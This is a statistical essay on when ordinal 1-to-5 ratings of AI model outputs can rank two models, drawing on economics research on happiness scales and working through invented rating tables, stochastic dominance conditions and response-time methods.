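# Comparing the quality of two AI models from ordinal human ratings without assuming a rating scale

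## What a human rating of a model's output records

Researchers and developers often judge an AI model by asking people to rate its outputs. A rater reads an answer or listens to a clip, then places it in one of a few ordered categories, most often numbered 1 to 5. Statisticians call such data ordinal because only the order of the categories has meaning, not the distances between them. A 4 is better than a 3, but the ratings don't show whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as the step from 4 to 5. Anyone who compares two models this way is inferring the quality of the outputs, which nobody observed, from the categories that raters chose.

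Economists face the same problem with surveys in which people report their happiness or health in a few ordered categories. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, derived the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness from such answers without assuming how happiness is distributed, and concluded that real data are unlikely ever to meet them. Kaplan and Zhao (2025), in *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data*, showed that researchers can still make a fair number of other comparisons, with examples ranging from mental health to bond ratings. We can derive results for AI models from theirs by treating each model's outputs as a group of respondents and each rating as a survey answer.

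### How evaluators collect ratings

Human rating has become less common but is still widely used. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. The share of papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025, while the share that used a language model as the judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%. A judge model that returns a score from 1 to 5 also produces ordinal data, so replacing human raters with one does not remove the problem of comparing ordinal ratings.

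For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in full. Of these, 22% used a Likert scale (a short run of ordered response options) and 21% used a numeric scale. Another 26% asked for a binary judgment, which can be treated as a rating with two categories, and 22% had raters choose between two outputs. Some papers used more than one method. Where papers gave the figures, the median study had three annotators and 170 rated samples. Only about half described the guidelines that raters worked from, which are the main thing that could show a reader what separates a 3 from a 4.

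In work on synthetic speech and audio, the five-point scale is a formal standard. Listeners choose among bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, and developers report the average as a "mean opinion score". *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate synthetic speech, describes this as the dominant protocol and reports that scores bunch near the top as systems improve. *AudioCALM* (2026), which presents a system for generating speech, sound and music, applies the same scale to 50 prompts per benchmark. The listeners in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) rated five speech systems without knowing which was which, and had a description for each category. A 1 meant speech they could barely understand, a 2 meant heavily robotic speech, and a 5 meant speech they could hardly tell from a real human voice. Such descriptions help listeners agree on where one category stops and the next begins, but they don't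 establish how the difference in quality between a 1 and a 2 compares with the difference between a 4 and a 5.

Text evaluations follow the same routine. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions, for a total of 29,140 ratings. The raters did not know which model had written an answer, and scored from 1 to 5 how faithful it was to a reference answer that experts had approved. The researchers then converted each rating into a deviation, (5 − rating)/4, and averaged the deviations. Under that formula, every one-category improvement, such as from "completely unfaithful" to "mostly unfaithful", removes 25 percentage points of deviation, although the raters never said these steps were equal. Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, plans to have native speakers rate translations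 into two languages of Namibia and Angola from 1 to 5 for adequacy and fluency, and to list the means on a leaderboard.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* that human ratings usually show that one method beats another but not by how much, whereas differences in automatic metrics can be interpreted. This matters when ratings are averaged, because which of two averages is higher can change if someone gives the same categories different numbers in the same order.

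### From quality to category

An evaluator samples prompts from some pool, each model answers them, and raters place every answer in one of J ordered categories, from 1 (worst) to J (best). Each rating is taken to reflect the answer's *latent quality*, which is continuous and unobserved. The usual models of ordinal data assume that a single quantity of this kind exists, though this is open to doubt.

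A rater moves from one category to the next at a *cutpoint*, a particular level of latent quality. Five categories need four cutpoints, c_1 < c_2 < c_3 < c_4. An answer at or below c_1 gets a 1, an answer above c_1 and up to c_2 gets a 2, and so on up to a 5 for an answer above c_4. Because quality is continuous, two answers with the same rating can still differ in quality. Similarly, Kaplan and Zhao note that of two people who both report "good" health, one can be healthier than the other.

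The full set of cutpoints is the rater's *reporting function*, which turns latent quality into a category. The term comes from *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function* (Oswald, 2008), where it means the mapping from a person's actual happiness to the happiness they report on a survey. Oswald objected that economists had drawn conclusions about actual happiness from how reported happiness changes with income. If people grow reluctant to approach the top of the scale, reported happiness will level off as income rises, even if actual happiness keeps rising in a straight line.

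Oswald checked the reporting function for height by asking 219 students to mark how tall they felt relative to their gender, on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and then measuring them. Within each sex, the marks rose roughly linearly with height. This check was possible because height can be measured directly. There is no objective measurement of the quality of an essay or an explanation to compare the ratings with, so the positions of the cutpoints stay unknown.

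The basic results are much easier to state if we assume that all raters share one set of cutpoints and apply it to every model. When the same people rate all the models blind, it is fairly safe to assume that each rater applies the same cutpoints to every model, since a rater who does not know which model produced an output has little reason to be stricter with one of them. The assumption that all raters share the same cutpoints is more doubtful. In happiness data, where the two groups being compared consist of different people, Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected a common reporting function, and raters of AI outputs may well differ from one another too.

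### Three invented models

The table shows invented ratings, from 1 to 5, for the outputs of three hypothetical models, A, B and C. The left half gives the percentage of each model's ratings in each category. The right half gives the *ordinal cumulative distribution function* (ordinal CDF), F(j), which is the share of a model's ratings in category j or lower. The table omits F(5) because it is always 1.

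| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | F(1) | F(2) | F(3) | F(4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 11% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 3.66 |
| B | 8% | 15% | 29% | 30% | 18% | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 3.35 |
| C | 10% | 12% | 16% | 22% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 3.70 |

C has the highest average rating by a narrow margin, followed by A and then B. C also has both the most 5s and the most 1s. The average equals 5 minus the sum of the four F values (for model A, 5 − 1.34 = 3.66), so it weights the four cutpoints equally, which is equivalent to assuming equal steps between ratings.

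The ordinal CDF connects the ratings to latent quality. Write F*(x) for the latent CDF, the share of a model's outputs whose quality is at or below the level x. A rating of j or lower occurs exactly when quality is at or below the cutpoint c_j, so the two shares must be equal:

F(j) = F*(c_j)

For model A, this means that 4% of outputs lie at or below c_1, 15% at or below c_2, 40% at or below c_3 and 75% at or below c_4. Each row of the table gives four points on a latent curve. We know the heights of these points but not their horizontal positions, which are the cutpoints.

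The same four points also give *quantiles* when read from share to quality level. The quantile Q(τ) is the quality level that a share τ of a model's outputs do not exceed. If ten answers are sorted from worst to best, Q(0.3) is the quality of the third. In the table, c_3 is the 0.40 quantile of model A and the 0.52 quantile of model B. Quantiles suit this problem because they depend only on order. If A's median quality is above B's, it stays above under any renumbering of the quality levels that keeps higher numbers for better outputs, whereas such a renumbering can reverse the order of their averages.

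One model has *latent dominance* over another when its latent quality quantile is at least as high at every τ, or equivalently when its latent CDF is nowhere higher. This is *first-order stochastic dominance* applied to latent quality. Suppose quality could be measured directly, and on three prompts one model scores 4, 6 and 8 while another scores 5, 7 and 2. Sorted from worst to best, the second model's scores are 2, 5 and 7, so the first model dominates even though it scores lower on two of the three prompts. Dominance compares the models' whole collections of outputs, which is different from what a study measures when raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt.

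*Ordinal dominance* is the counterpart that can be read from the table. One model has it over another if its ordinal CDF is no higher than the other's at every category. A has ordinal dominance over B, because A's values are 0.04, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.75, while B's are 0.08, 0.23, 0.52 and 0.82. Neither A nor C has ordinal dominance over the other, because C has a larger share of ratings in the bottom two categories and in the top one. The latent relation does not automatically follow from the ordinal one, because it depends on the whole of each curve, including the parts within categories, while the ordinal relation depends on only four points.

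### What the table leaves open

Four points can fit very different distributions of latent quality, as model A alone shows. If its latent quality follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cutpoints that reproduce A's row are about −1.75, −1.04, −0.25 and 0.67, and the gaps between them are fairly even. If quality is instead uniform between 0 and 100, so that every level in that range is equally common, the cutpoints are 4, 15, 40 and 75, and the last gap is more than three times the first. Both distributions fit the row perfectly, and ten thousand more ratings with the same shares would not help to choose between them.

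The two versions can describe the same outputs in the same order, using different numbers. A *cardinalization* assigns numbers to quality levels in a way that preserves their order, and changing it can give a single model's latent distribution almost any shape. This is why Kaplan and Zhao remark that each latent distribution, on its own, is not even partially identified. A second model adds a constraint. If A's quality is uniform from 0 to 100 and the raters use the same cutpoints for B, then B's latent CDF must equal 0.08 at quality 4, 0.23 at 15, 0.52 at 40 and 0.82 at 75. Between those levels it can rise in any way.

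*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines *partial identification* as a situation in which the data and assumptions together confine a quantity to a set that excludes some logically possible values but still contains more than one. For example, the share of A's outputs at or below a given quality level between c_2 and c_3 is at least 0.15 and at most 0.40, and the ratings don't support a narrower range.

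Many researchers resolve this ambiguity by assuming a shape for the distribution of the scores underlying the ratings. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) models human ratings in AI evaluation with latent scores and estimated thresholds, and takes the shape from an ordinal logistic model. Bond and Lang found that happiness research also relies heavily on an assumed bell curve or logistic curve, and showed that plausible transformations reverse the published results in nine prominent areas of that research. Assuming a shape may be reasonable in a given study, but a conclusion that needs the assumption doesn't follow from the ratings alone.

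Sampling error is a separate problem. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the usual approach, in which identification analysis treats the distribution behind the data as known and statistical inference accounts for the sample being finite. So the shares for A, B and C count as exact for now, as if raters had judged every output the models could give to the prompts in the pool.

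Infinitely many pairs of latent distributions fit any two rows of the table. The problem is still worth pursuing because, as Kaplan and Zhao observe, all of those pairs sometimes have a property in common. The task is to find which statements about the latent distributions hold for every latent shape and every placement of the cutpoints compatible with the table. For example, 60% of A's outputs lie above the third cutpoint and only 48% of B's do, wherever that cutpoint is. The claim that c_4 is further from c_3 than c_2 is from c_1 does not meet this condition, since renumbering the quality levels can reverse it. More useful claims, such as that A is better than B throughout or that C's quality varies more than A's, have to meet it as well.

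## Why average ratings can rank two models either way

With the five rating categories numbered 1 to 5, model C has a higher average rating than model A, 3.70 to 3.66. With the same categories numbered 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, A leads by 4.62 to 4.60, even though the raters' judgments and the order of the categories haven't changed. Nothing in the ratings favors one numbering over the other, so they can't establish which model is better on average.

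An evaluator can change the numbers in two ways. One is to relabel the categories, which gives every output rated 4 the same new score. The other is to transform latent quality, which can also change the distances between outputs that received the same rating. Relabelling can reverse only some rankings of averages, while transforming latent quality can in principle reverse almost any. Most of the debate in economics has been about whether the transformations required are believable.

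### Relabelling the categories

Give category j the score s_j, and let the gap g_j be the step from s_j up to the next score. The average rating on a five-category scale is then

average = s_5 − [g_1·F(1) + g_2·F(2) + g_3·F(3) + g_4·F(4)]

To see why, start every output at the top score and subtract the gap g_j from each output that did not get past category j. The top score is the same for all models, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

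A's average − C's average = 0.06g_1 + 0.07g_2 − 0.02g_3 − 0.15g_4

Each coefficient is C's ordinal CDF minus A's at that category. With equal gaps of 1, the total is −0.04 and C leads. Doubling the first gap raises the total to +0.02, so A leads. An evaluator who cares most about avoiding terrible answers will rank A first, and one who cares most about excellent answers will rank C first.

For A and B, the same subtraction gives 0.04g_1 + 0.08g_2 + 0.12g_3 + 0.07g_4. All four coefficients are positive because A ordinally dominates B, and the gaps are positive because a better category must get a higher score. So A leads under every relabelling. If the scores run from 1 to 5, the gaps add up to 4 and A's lead is between 0.16 and 0.48. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) proves more generally that relabelling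 cannot change the sign of a variable's effect on average reported happiness if and only if the variable's effects on all the cumulative shares have the same sign.

If neither model ordinally dominates the other, some scale can always reverse their ranking by average rating, but that scale may be unusual. B has fewer 1s than C, but C has more ratings at or above each of 3, 4 and 5. If the scores assigned to ratings 2 through 5 are one point apart, B has the higher average only when the scores for 1 and 2 differ by more than 18.5, as with scores of 1, 20, 21, 22 and 23.

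### Transforming quality itself

A has a higher average rating than B under every relabelling, but A's average latent quality could still be lower, because relabelling treats all the outputs in a category as equally good. Suppose that, for both models, the outputs in each category from 1 to 4 have an average quality equal to their rating, and that A's 5s have an average quality of 5. If B's 5s average 6.8, then B's overall average quality is 3.67 and A's is 3.66, with no change in the ratings.

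This example is easy to dismiss because the top category has no upper limit, so we can imagine any values we like inside it. Bond and Lang instead start from an assumption that researchers already make, that under some cardinalization both groups follow distributions from the same two-parameter family, such as the normal or the logistic, each with its own centre m and spread s. They prove that if the spreads differ, another cardinalization reverses the ranking of the averages.

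The proof is short. Let G be the shared curve, so that the share of group i at or below level u is G((u − m_i)/s_i). The two groups' curves meet where (u − m_1)/s_1 = (u − m_2)/s_2, which gives

u* = (m_2·s_1 − m_1·s_2)/(s_1 − s_2)

The crossing is at a finite point whenever s_1 and s_2 differ. The group with the larger spread has more members both far below and far above the crossing, so neither group has latent dominance. A ranking of averages holds under every cardinalization only if there is dominance. Otherwise, we can stretch the part of the scale where the trailing group does better until that group has the higher average. Equal spreads would prevent this reversal, but Bond and Lang point out that two spreads estimated from large samples will almost never be identical.

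In Bond and Lang's main example, 20% of one group report being "not too happy", 60% "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy". In the other group the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%. The second group has ordinal dominance, so no relabelling can put the first group ahead. Bond and Lang set the cutpoints at 0 and 1 and fit normal curves. The first group then has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and the second has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. The curves cross at about the 13th percentile, and below that point the second group is less happy.

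To exploit the crossing, replace every happiness level X with −e^(−kX), where k is a positive constant (c in Bond and Lang's notation). This keeps everyone in the same order and stretches the bottom of the scale. If X is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the new average is

−exp(−kμ + k²σ²/2)

A larger variance now lowers the average. The two groups tie when

k = 2(μ_2 − μ_1)/(σ_2² − σ_1²) = 2(0.60 − 0.50)/(0.68² − 0.59²) ≈ 1.75

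With any larger k, the first group ranks higher. At k = 2, for instance, the averages are −0.745 and −0.767. If the group with the higher mean has the smaller variance, the transformation e^(kX) reverses the ranking instead, by stretching the top of the scale.

In a 2016 draft, Bond and Lang treated values up to 2 as plausible, which includes 1.75, and values above 3 as quite implausible. Their empirical appendix compares the resulting skew with that of American incomes, which corresponds to kσ = 1.29. In this example kσ is between 1.0 and 1.2, so happiness would be less skewed than income. The example's weak point is that the curves cross below the lower cutpoint, among people who all gave the same answer, so the crossing comes from the assumed normal shape and not from anything respondents reported.

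Assuming a normal distribution can reverse ordinal dominance even without a further transformation. Bond and Lang imagine two groups in which 55% of people are "not too happy". The other 45% are "very happy" in the first group and only "pretty happy" in the second, so the first group looks better off. But a normal distribution can leave the middle category empty only if its variance is infinite. Because more than half of the first group is below the lower cutpoint, its mean then goes to minus infinity, which ranks it below the second group.

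### Nine findings about happiness

The nine findings that Bond and Lang reexamined concern national income, age, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, rankings of countries, a programme that helped American families leave poor neighbourhoods, marriage, children, the decline in women's happiness relative to men's, and disability. None met Bond and Lang's conditions for ranking averages without assuming a distribution. In each case they also rejected equal variances, so the theorem applied.

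Some results were easy to reverse. The Easterlin paradox is the observation that average happiness does not rise as a country gets richer. In the American data, if happiness is assumed to be normally distributed, its mean is slightly lower when national income is higher, but its variance is also smaller. A left-skewed transformation with k = 0.68 is enough to make the relationship between mean happiness and income positive, although it becomes significant at the 5% level only at k = 2.25.

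The rankings of 57 countries changed much more. In Bond and Lang's 2016 draft, Ghana is among the five happiest countries if happiness is normally distributed, first if the distribution is skewed right with k = 2, and 55th if it is skewed left by the same amount. Richer countries were happier under the left skew and less happy under the right skew.

Other results were harder to reverse. A left skew of k = 0.75 removed the statistical significance of the decline in women's relative happiness, but reversing the estimate took k = 3.75. In the draft, the finding that married Americans are happier than those who never married held under every plausible transformation. But in the British data that Bond and Lang used later, Kaiser and Vendrik report that reversing it took only k = 0.32 for men, compared with k = 2.69 for women.

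Bond and Lang suggest that happiness data could still be useful if economists agreed on restrictions, which would have to come from outside the survey. For example, economists might assume that unhappiness varies more than happiness does, which would rule out right-skewed distributions. Under that restriction, the benefit of moving out of a poor neighbourhood is robust.

### How far the scale would have to bend

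Kaiser and Vendrik argue that if all the cumulative shares move in the same direction, a reversal is highly speculative, because it has to come from opposite effects in an extreme tail that nobody has observed. They also argue that many reversals imply that people use the scale in a bizarre way. For example, applying e^(kX) with k = 1 to answers from 0 to 10 makes the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1.

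Some experiments suggest that people space categories fairly evenly. Van Praag asked people to assign numbers from 1 to 1,000 to verbal labels. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average numbers were 0.09 for "very bad", 0.20 for "bad", 0.47 for "not bad, not good", 0.67 for "good" and 0.87 for "very good". Studer compared Dutch respondents' answers on a continuous slider with their answers on a ten-point scale, and most gaps between cutpoints were between 0.4 and 1.8 times as large as the previous gap. *The comparability of subjective scales* makes a theoretical case that people who want others to understand them will read a scale the way they expect others to read it, which makes their answers comparable.

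Kaiser and Vendrik then tested five effects on life satisfaction in 557,999 observations from a German panel survey. No relabelling could reverse the harm from unemployment in any of their models. Relabelling could reverse some of the effects of income, marriage, children and disability, but nearly every reversal required a k above 1. The exception was an effect of having children that was already close to zero.

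The sizes of the effects were much less robust than their signs. Even under mild transformations (k = 0.4 in either direction), the extra household income needed to compensate an unemployed person ranged from about €93,000 to €274,000.

A larger study gives less reassurance about signs. In the June 2026 revision of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measure how uneven a scale is by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its points by the largest standard deviation possible. The result is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range. British and American respondents used sliders to show how far apart they considered the points on a life satisfaction scale to be, and the average unevenness was 0.174.

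They then recalculated the results of 73 papers on wellbeing. Plausible relabellings could reverse about 25% of the results, and allowing any relabelling raised that to about 60%. Precise estimates were much more robust. Roughly 95% of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under every relabelling.

The table below applies both approaches to the invented models. For relabelling, it gives the smallest unevenness, on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, at which the two averages tie. For latent transformations, it gives Bond and Lang's k. Calculating k requires normal curves. Curves with means of 0, −0.28 and 0.25 and standard deviations of 1, 1.04 and 1.59 reproduce the rows for A, B and C to within about one percentage point.

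| Ranking with scores 1 to 5 | Unevenness at which relabelling produces a tie | k at which a latent transformation produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| C over B | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| A over B | impossible | about 7 |

C's lead over A is fragile by either method. Scores of 1, 2.1, 3.2, 4.2 and 5 are enough to put A ahead, by 3.791 to 3.788. But a more uneven scale doesn't necessarily put A ahead. With Van Praag's five averages as scores, the unevenness is about 0.17 and C still leads, by 0.602 to 0.594. The ranking in a close contest depends on which gaps between scores are wide, and the evidence on that is poor. In the September 2025 version of Kaiser and Lepinteur's paper, four ways of measuring scale use all gave mild unevenness but markedly different shapes.

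A's lead over B supports Kaiser and Vendrik's argument. Under the fitted curves, B overtakes A only about seven standard deviations above A's mean, and fewer than one output in a billion lies that far out. The theorem is still correct, but a reversal that depends on such rare outputs has no practical importance.

The two methods give different results for C and B. The mildest relabelling that produces a tie has to treat a 4 and a 5 as equally good, which is hard to believe. The latent transformation is milder than the skew of American incomes. It works because C's fitted curve has a long lower tail, which implies that some of the outputs rated 1 are far worse than the others. Whether C really produces such outputs is an empirical question that the ratings can't resolve, because a bad output and a far worse one both get a 1.

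So defending average ratings requires an assumption about differences within categories as well as evidence about the gaps between categories. Kaiser and Lepinteur state that the differences within categories must either point in the same direction as the overall effect or be too small to cancel it. They tested this by asking people to choose a category and then their position within it. For standard variables such as income and unemployment, the finer answers led to nearly the same estimates as the categories alone.

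That is useful evidence about life satisfaction, but the follow-up question still used a bounded scale, which leaves little room for a long tail to appear. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to AI outputs. An evaluator may give the lowest rating to both a clumsy answer and a dangerous one, and may think the difference between them is larger than the difference between a 2 and a 5.

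### The same complaint about ratings of generated text

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) raised a similar objection to averaging human ratings of generated text in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. They argued that averaging assumes equal distances between adjacent ratings, which nobody can verify. They cited a survey by Amidei and colleagues in which 31 of 38 papers made this assumption and only one justified it.

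They also showed that equal distances would not be enough. Suppose raters perceive quality on a scale from 0 to 5 and round it up to the next whole number. Every answer from one system has a quality of 4.0, so its average rating is 4.0. Half of another system's answers have a quality of 3.1 and get a 4, and the other half have a quality of 4.1 and get a 5. The second system's average rating is 4.5, although its average quality is only 3.6. In general, rounding reverses the ranking when it raises the worse system's average, relative to the better system's, by more than the true difference in their average quality. The cutpoints in this example are known and evenly spaced, so the reversal comes entirely from differences within categories.

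Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ran an experiment with stories written by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3. They expected five results, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. Averaged five-point ratings recovered only two of these results, while asking people to estimate how likely they were to prefer one system to another recovered all five.

This is weaker evidence against averaging than it may seem, because the five expectations were themselves assumptions and the two methods differed in more than how they combined the answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also recommend continuous scales for some tasks. These would reduce the loss from rounding, but the difference in quality between a rater's 60 and 80 need not equal the difference between their 40 and 60.

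*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports, citing Howcroft and Rieser (2021), that treating ordinal ratings as evenly spaced makes studies even less able to detect real differences. The typical human evaluation already has too few texts to detect small differences. This problem is separate from reversal, because a study may miss a difference between two models even when every numbering of the categories would rank them the same way.

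The wider dispute over whether ordinal data can be treated as interval data, meaning data with equal steps, is almost a century old. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviews it for human-computer interaction. Likert recommended adding up or averaging the answers to several related questions, and some statisticians still defend treating such totals as interval data because the standard methods are robust. Others reply that averaging ordinal answers cannot create equal steps. There is much more agreement that researchers should not treat the answer to a single question, such as an overall rating of an AI output, as interval data.

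Despite that agreement, researchers still often compare averages. In 94 papers from the field's main 2024 conference, Syiem and Velloso counted 71 analyses of variance and 84 t-tests on ordinal data, all of which compare averages. They found only ten uses of cumulative link models, the form of ordinal regression they recommend.

They also warn that a test can assume equal steps between ratings even if it doesn't assume a bell curve. One example is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which appeared 61 times. It subtracts one rating from the other in each pair before ranking the differences, so it treats a move from 1 to 3 as larger than a move from 4 to 5.

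A cumulative link model estimates the cutpoints c_j instead of assuming they are evenly spaced. In its simplest form, the probability that a model's output gets a rating of j or lower is G(c_j − b), where b is the model's advantage on the latent scale and G is a curve the researcher chooses, usually normal or logistic. The calculation uses only the categories and their order, so scores of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 give the same result as scores of 1 to 5.

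This solves the relabelling problem but not Bond and Lang's. The simple form gives every model the same spread, so whichever model has the larger b has latent dominance by assumption. Bond and Lang call that assumption untenable, at least without prior evidence for it. If the researcher lets the spreads differ, the fitted curves cross and some cardinalization reverses the order of the averages. The ranking of A and C is fragile because their fitted standard deviations differ (1 and 1.59), and the simple form would leave out that difference.

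## What it takes to show that one model is better throughout

The simple cumulative link model assumes latent dominance. An evaluator who doesn't want to assume it has to look for evidence of it in the ratings, which can easily refute dominance but can almost never prove it.

### One category is enough to refute dominance

Suppose A has latent dominance over B, so A's latent CDF is nowhere higher than B's. Then it is no higher at the four cutpoints either. If raters use the same cutpoints for both models, it follows that

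F_A(j) = F\*_A(c_j) ≤ F\*_B(c_j) = F_B(j) for every category j

So latent dominance implies ordinal dominance. If ordinal dominance fails at even one category, latent dominance fails too, whatever the shape of the latent distributions.

The first cutpoint rules out latent dominance for C, and the fourth rules it out for A. So neither model is better throughout, whatever numbers are used for the scale.

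Neither B nor C is better than the other throughout, but the evidence against C is weaker. C does worse than B only at the first cutpoint, where 10% of C's outputs have the lowest rating, compared with 8% of B's. In a small sample, a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance.

### Why A's lead over B falls short of proof

If A dominates B in latent quality, it also has ordinal dominance over B, but ordinal dominance doesn't imply dominance in latent quality. Suppose again that A's latent quality is uniform from 0 to 100, which puts the cutpoints at 4, 15, 40 and 75, and that all of B's 5s, 18% of its outputs, have a quality between 100 and 110. Those outputs are better than anything A produces, so A doesn't dominate B in latent quality.

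| Quality level | 4 | 15 | 40 | 75 | 82 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A's outputs at or below it | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of B's outputs at or below it | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 |

At each cutpoint, A's curve is below B's, which is necessary to match the ratings. Past the fourth cutpoint, B's curve stays flat while A's keeps rising, and the two curves cross at a quality of 82. Above that, B is ahead, and its best 18% of outputs are better than anything A produces.

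The curves can cross even if quality has a ceiling, with no answer better than perfect. A's 5s could all lie just above the fourth cutpoint while B's 5s all lie near the ceiling. Bond and Lang note that in their three-category examples the curves cross even if happiness is uniformly distributed between a minimum and a maximum, although bounded happiness also allows cases in which they don't.

A crossing can also go undetected within the other categories. If A's 3s all lie just above the second cutpoint and B's 3s all lie just below the third, then at some point between the two cutpoints, 40% of A's outputs fall below that point but only 23% of B's do.

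None of this makes a crossing likely. Under the normal curves fitted earlier, B's lead at the top would be negligible, but that conclusion depends on assuming a normal shape. The ratings would be the same if B's best outputs were far better than A's.

### The exact condition

To find out when ratings do guarantee dominance, take the least favorable arrangement inside each category. At a quality level x between c_(j−1) and c_j, the share of A's outputs at or below x can be as high as F_A(j), which happens if all of A's outputs in category j lie below x. The share of B's can be as low as F_B(j−1), which happens if all of B's outputs in that category lie above x. Ratings can't rule out both happening at once. A is therefore certain to have latent dominance over B only if

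F_A(j) ≤ F_B(j−1) for every j from 1 to J, with F(0) = 0

Some arrangement within the categories produces a crossing if and only if the condition fails at one or more categories. Liu and Netzer (2023) give a full proof in *Happy Times*, though they credit the result to earlier work. They also prove that an evaluator who assumes no distribution needs exactly the same condition just to be certain that A's average quality is higher.

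Another way to put it is that A has to keep its ordinal dominance even after we lower every one of its ratings by a category, turning 5s into 4s and 1s into 0s. A and B are nowhere near that:

| Category j | F_A(j) | F_B(j−1) | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.08 | No |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.23 | No |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.52 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 0.82 | No |

With three categories, the condition has three parts. For j = 1, F_A(1) must be 0, so A never gets the lowest rating. For j = 3, F_B(2) must be 1, so B never gets the highest. For j = 2, F_A(2) can't exceed F_B(1). Since B never gets the highest rating, this means that A's share in the top category is at least as large as B's share in the middle one. Bond and Lang give the same three requirements for ranking two groups without assuming a distribution.

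An invented pair of models, unrelated to A, B and C, meets them:

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Weaker model | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Only the middle category is in doubt, because no other category contains outputs from both models. Suppose all of the stronger model's outputs in that category are worse than all of the weaker model's. Then 30% of the stronger model's outputs and 40% of the weaker model's fall below a quality level between the two sets, so the stronger model is still ahead.

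Real ratings almost never meet this condition, which requires that the stronger model never get the lowest rating and the weaker model never get the highest. A single rater who misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button can break it. The condition is stricter still with only two categories, because every output of the stronger model must be rated good and every output of the weaker model bad. None of the nine happiness findings met it. In the American data on national income, for example, Bond and Lang report that some respondents chose each of the three answers in every year.

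The stronger model could still get a 1 even if no rater in a small evaluation happened to give it one, so the evaluation might only seem to meet the condition. A 1 is more likely to turn up with more ratings.

A finer scale would weaken the requirement for the middle categories but not for the lowest and highest. If each of 100 categories held about 1% of the ratings, then F_B(j−1) would be close to F_B(j), and the requirement for most categories would be little stronger than ordinal dominance. But the lowest category would still have to contain none of A's outputs, and the highest none of B's. An evaluator can instead rank the models only at particular quantiles, which has much weaker requirements, or collect a different kind of data.

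### Ranking outputs within a category

Ratings don't show the order of the outputs within each category. Evaluators of AI models can sometimes get this order directly by asking raters to rank A's 5s and B's 5s against each other. Because dominance depends only on order, a reliable ranking of all the outputs would show whether one model dominated the other in the sample. Happiness researchers don't have this option because nobody can directly compare two people's happiness.

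Comparing the outputs directly is difficult because they answer different prompts. A rater would have to decide whether an excellent summary is better than an excellent proof, and make a great many such comparisons. Response times provide the same information with less effort, because software can record them while raters do their ordinary work.

### What a quick answer might reveal

Liu and Netzer assume that people answer more quickly when what they are judging is far from the cutpoint. For example, someone who is very happy will say "happy" faster than someone who is only just happy. Psychologists call this the *chronometric effect*. Kellogg showed in 1931 that people identify the brighter of two lights faster when the lights differ more in brightness, and later researchers found the same pattern in choices between lotteries and between foods. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer had already used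 the effect in *Time will tell* (2018) to infer what people prefer when their choices are noisy, without assuming a distribution for the noise.

Applied to AI models, the method would work as follows. Raters decide only whether each output is acceptable, so there is one cutpoint, c. By the premise, a rater accepts an output within t seconds if its quality is at least some distance d(t) above c, and rejects it within t seconds if its quality is at least d(t) below c. Nobody knows these distances, but they shrink as t grows, and they have to be the same for both models. As a share of all of a model's outputs,

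accepted within t seconds = 1 − F\*(c + d(t))

rejected within t seconds = F\*(c − d(t))

Each time limit therefore lets us compare the two latent CDFs at one level above the cutpoint and one level below it. Together, the time limits cover the whole range of quality. A has latent dominance over B if, at every time limit, raters have accepted at least as large a share of A's outputs as of B's and rejected no larger a share of A's than of B's.

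In the invented figures below, the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls at c_3, so raters accept 60% of A's outputs and 48% of B's.

| Time limit | A accepted | B accepted | A rejected | B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 10 seconds | 27% | 19% | 13% | 20% |
| 20 seconds | 48% | 37% | 30% | 41% |
| None | 60% | 48% | 40% | 52% |

A passes at all four limits. If raters had instead accepted 11% of B's outputs within five seconds, A would have failed, because a larger share of B's outputs than of A's would be far above the cutpoint. B's quality would then be higher than A's at the 0.90 quantile.

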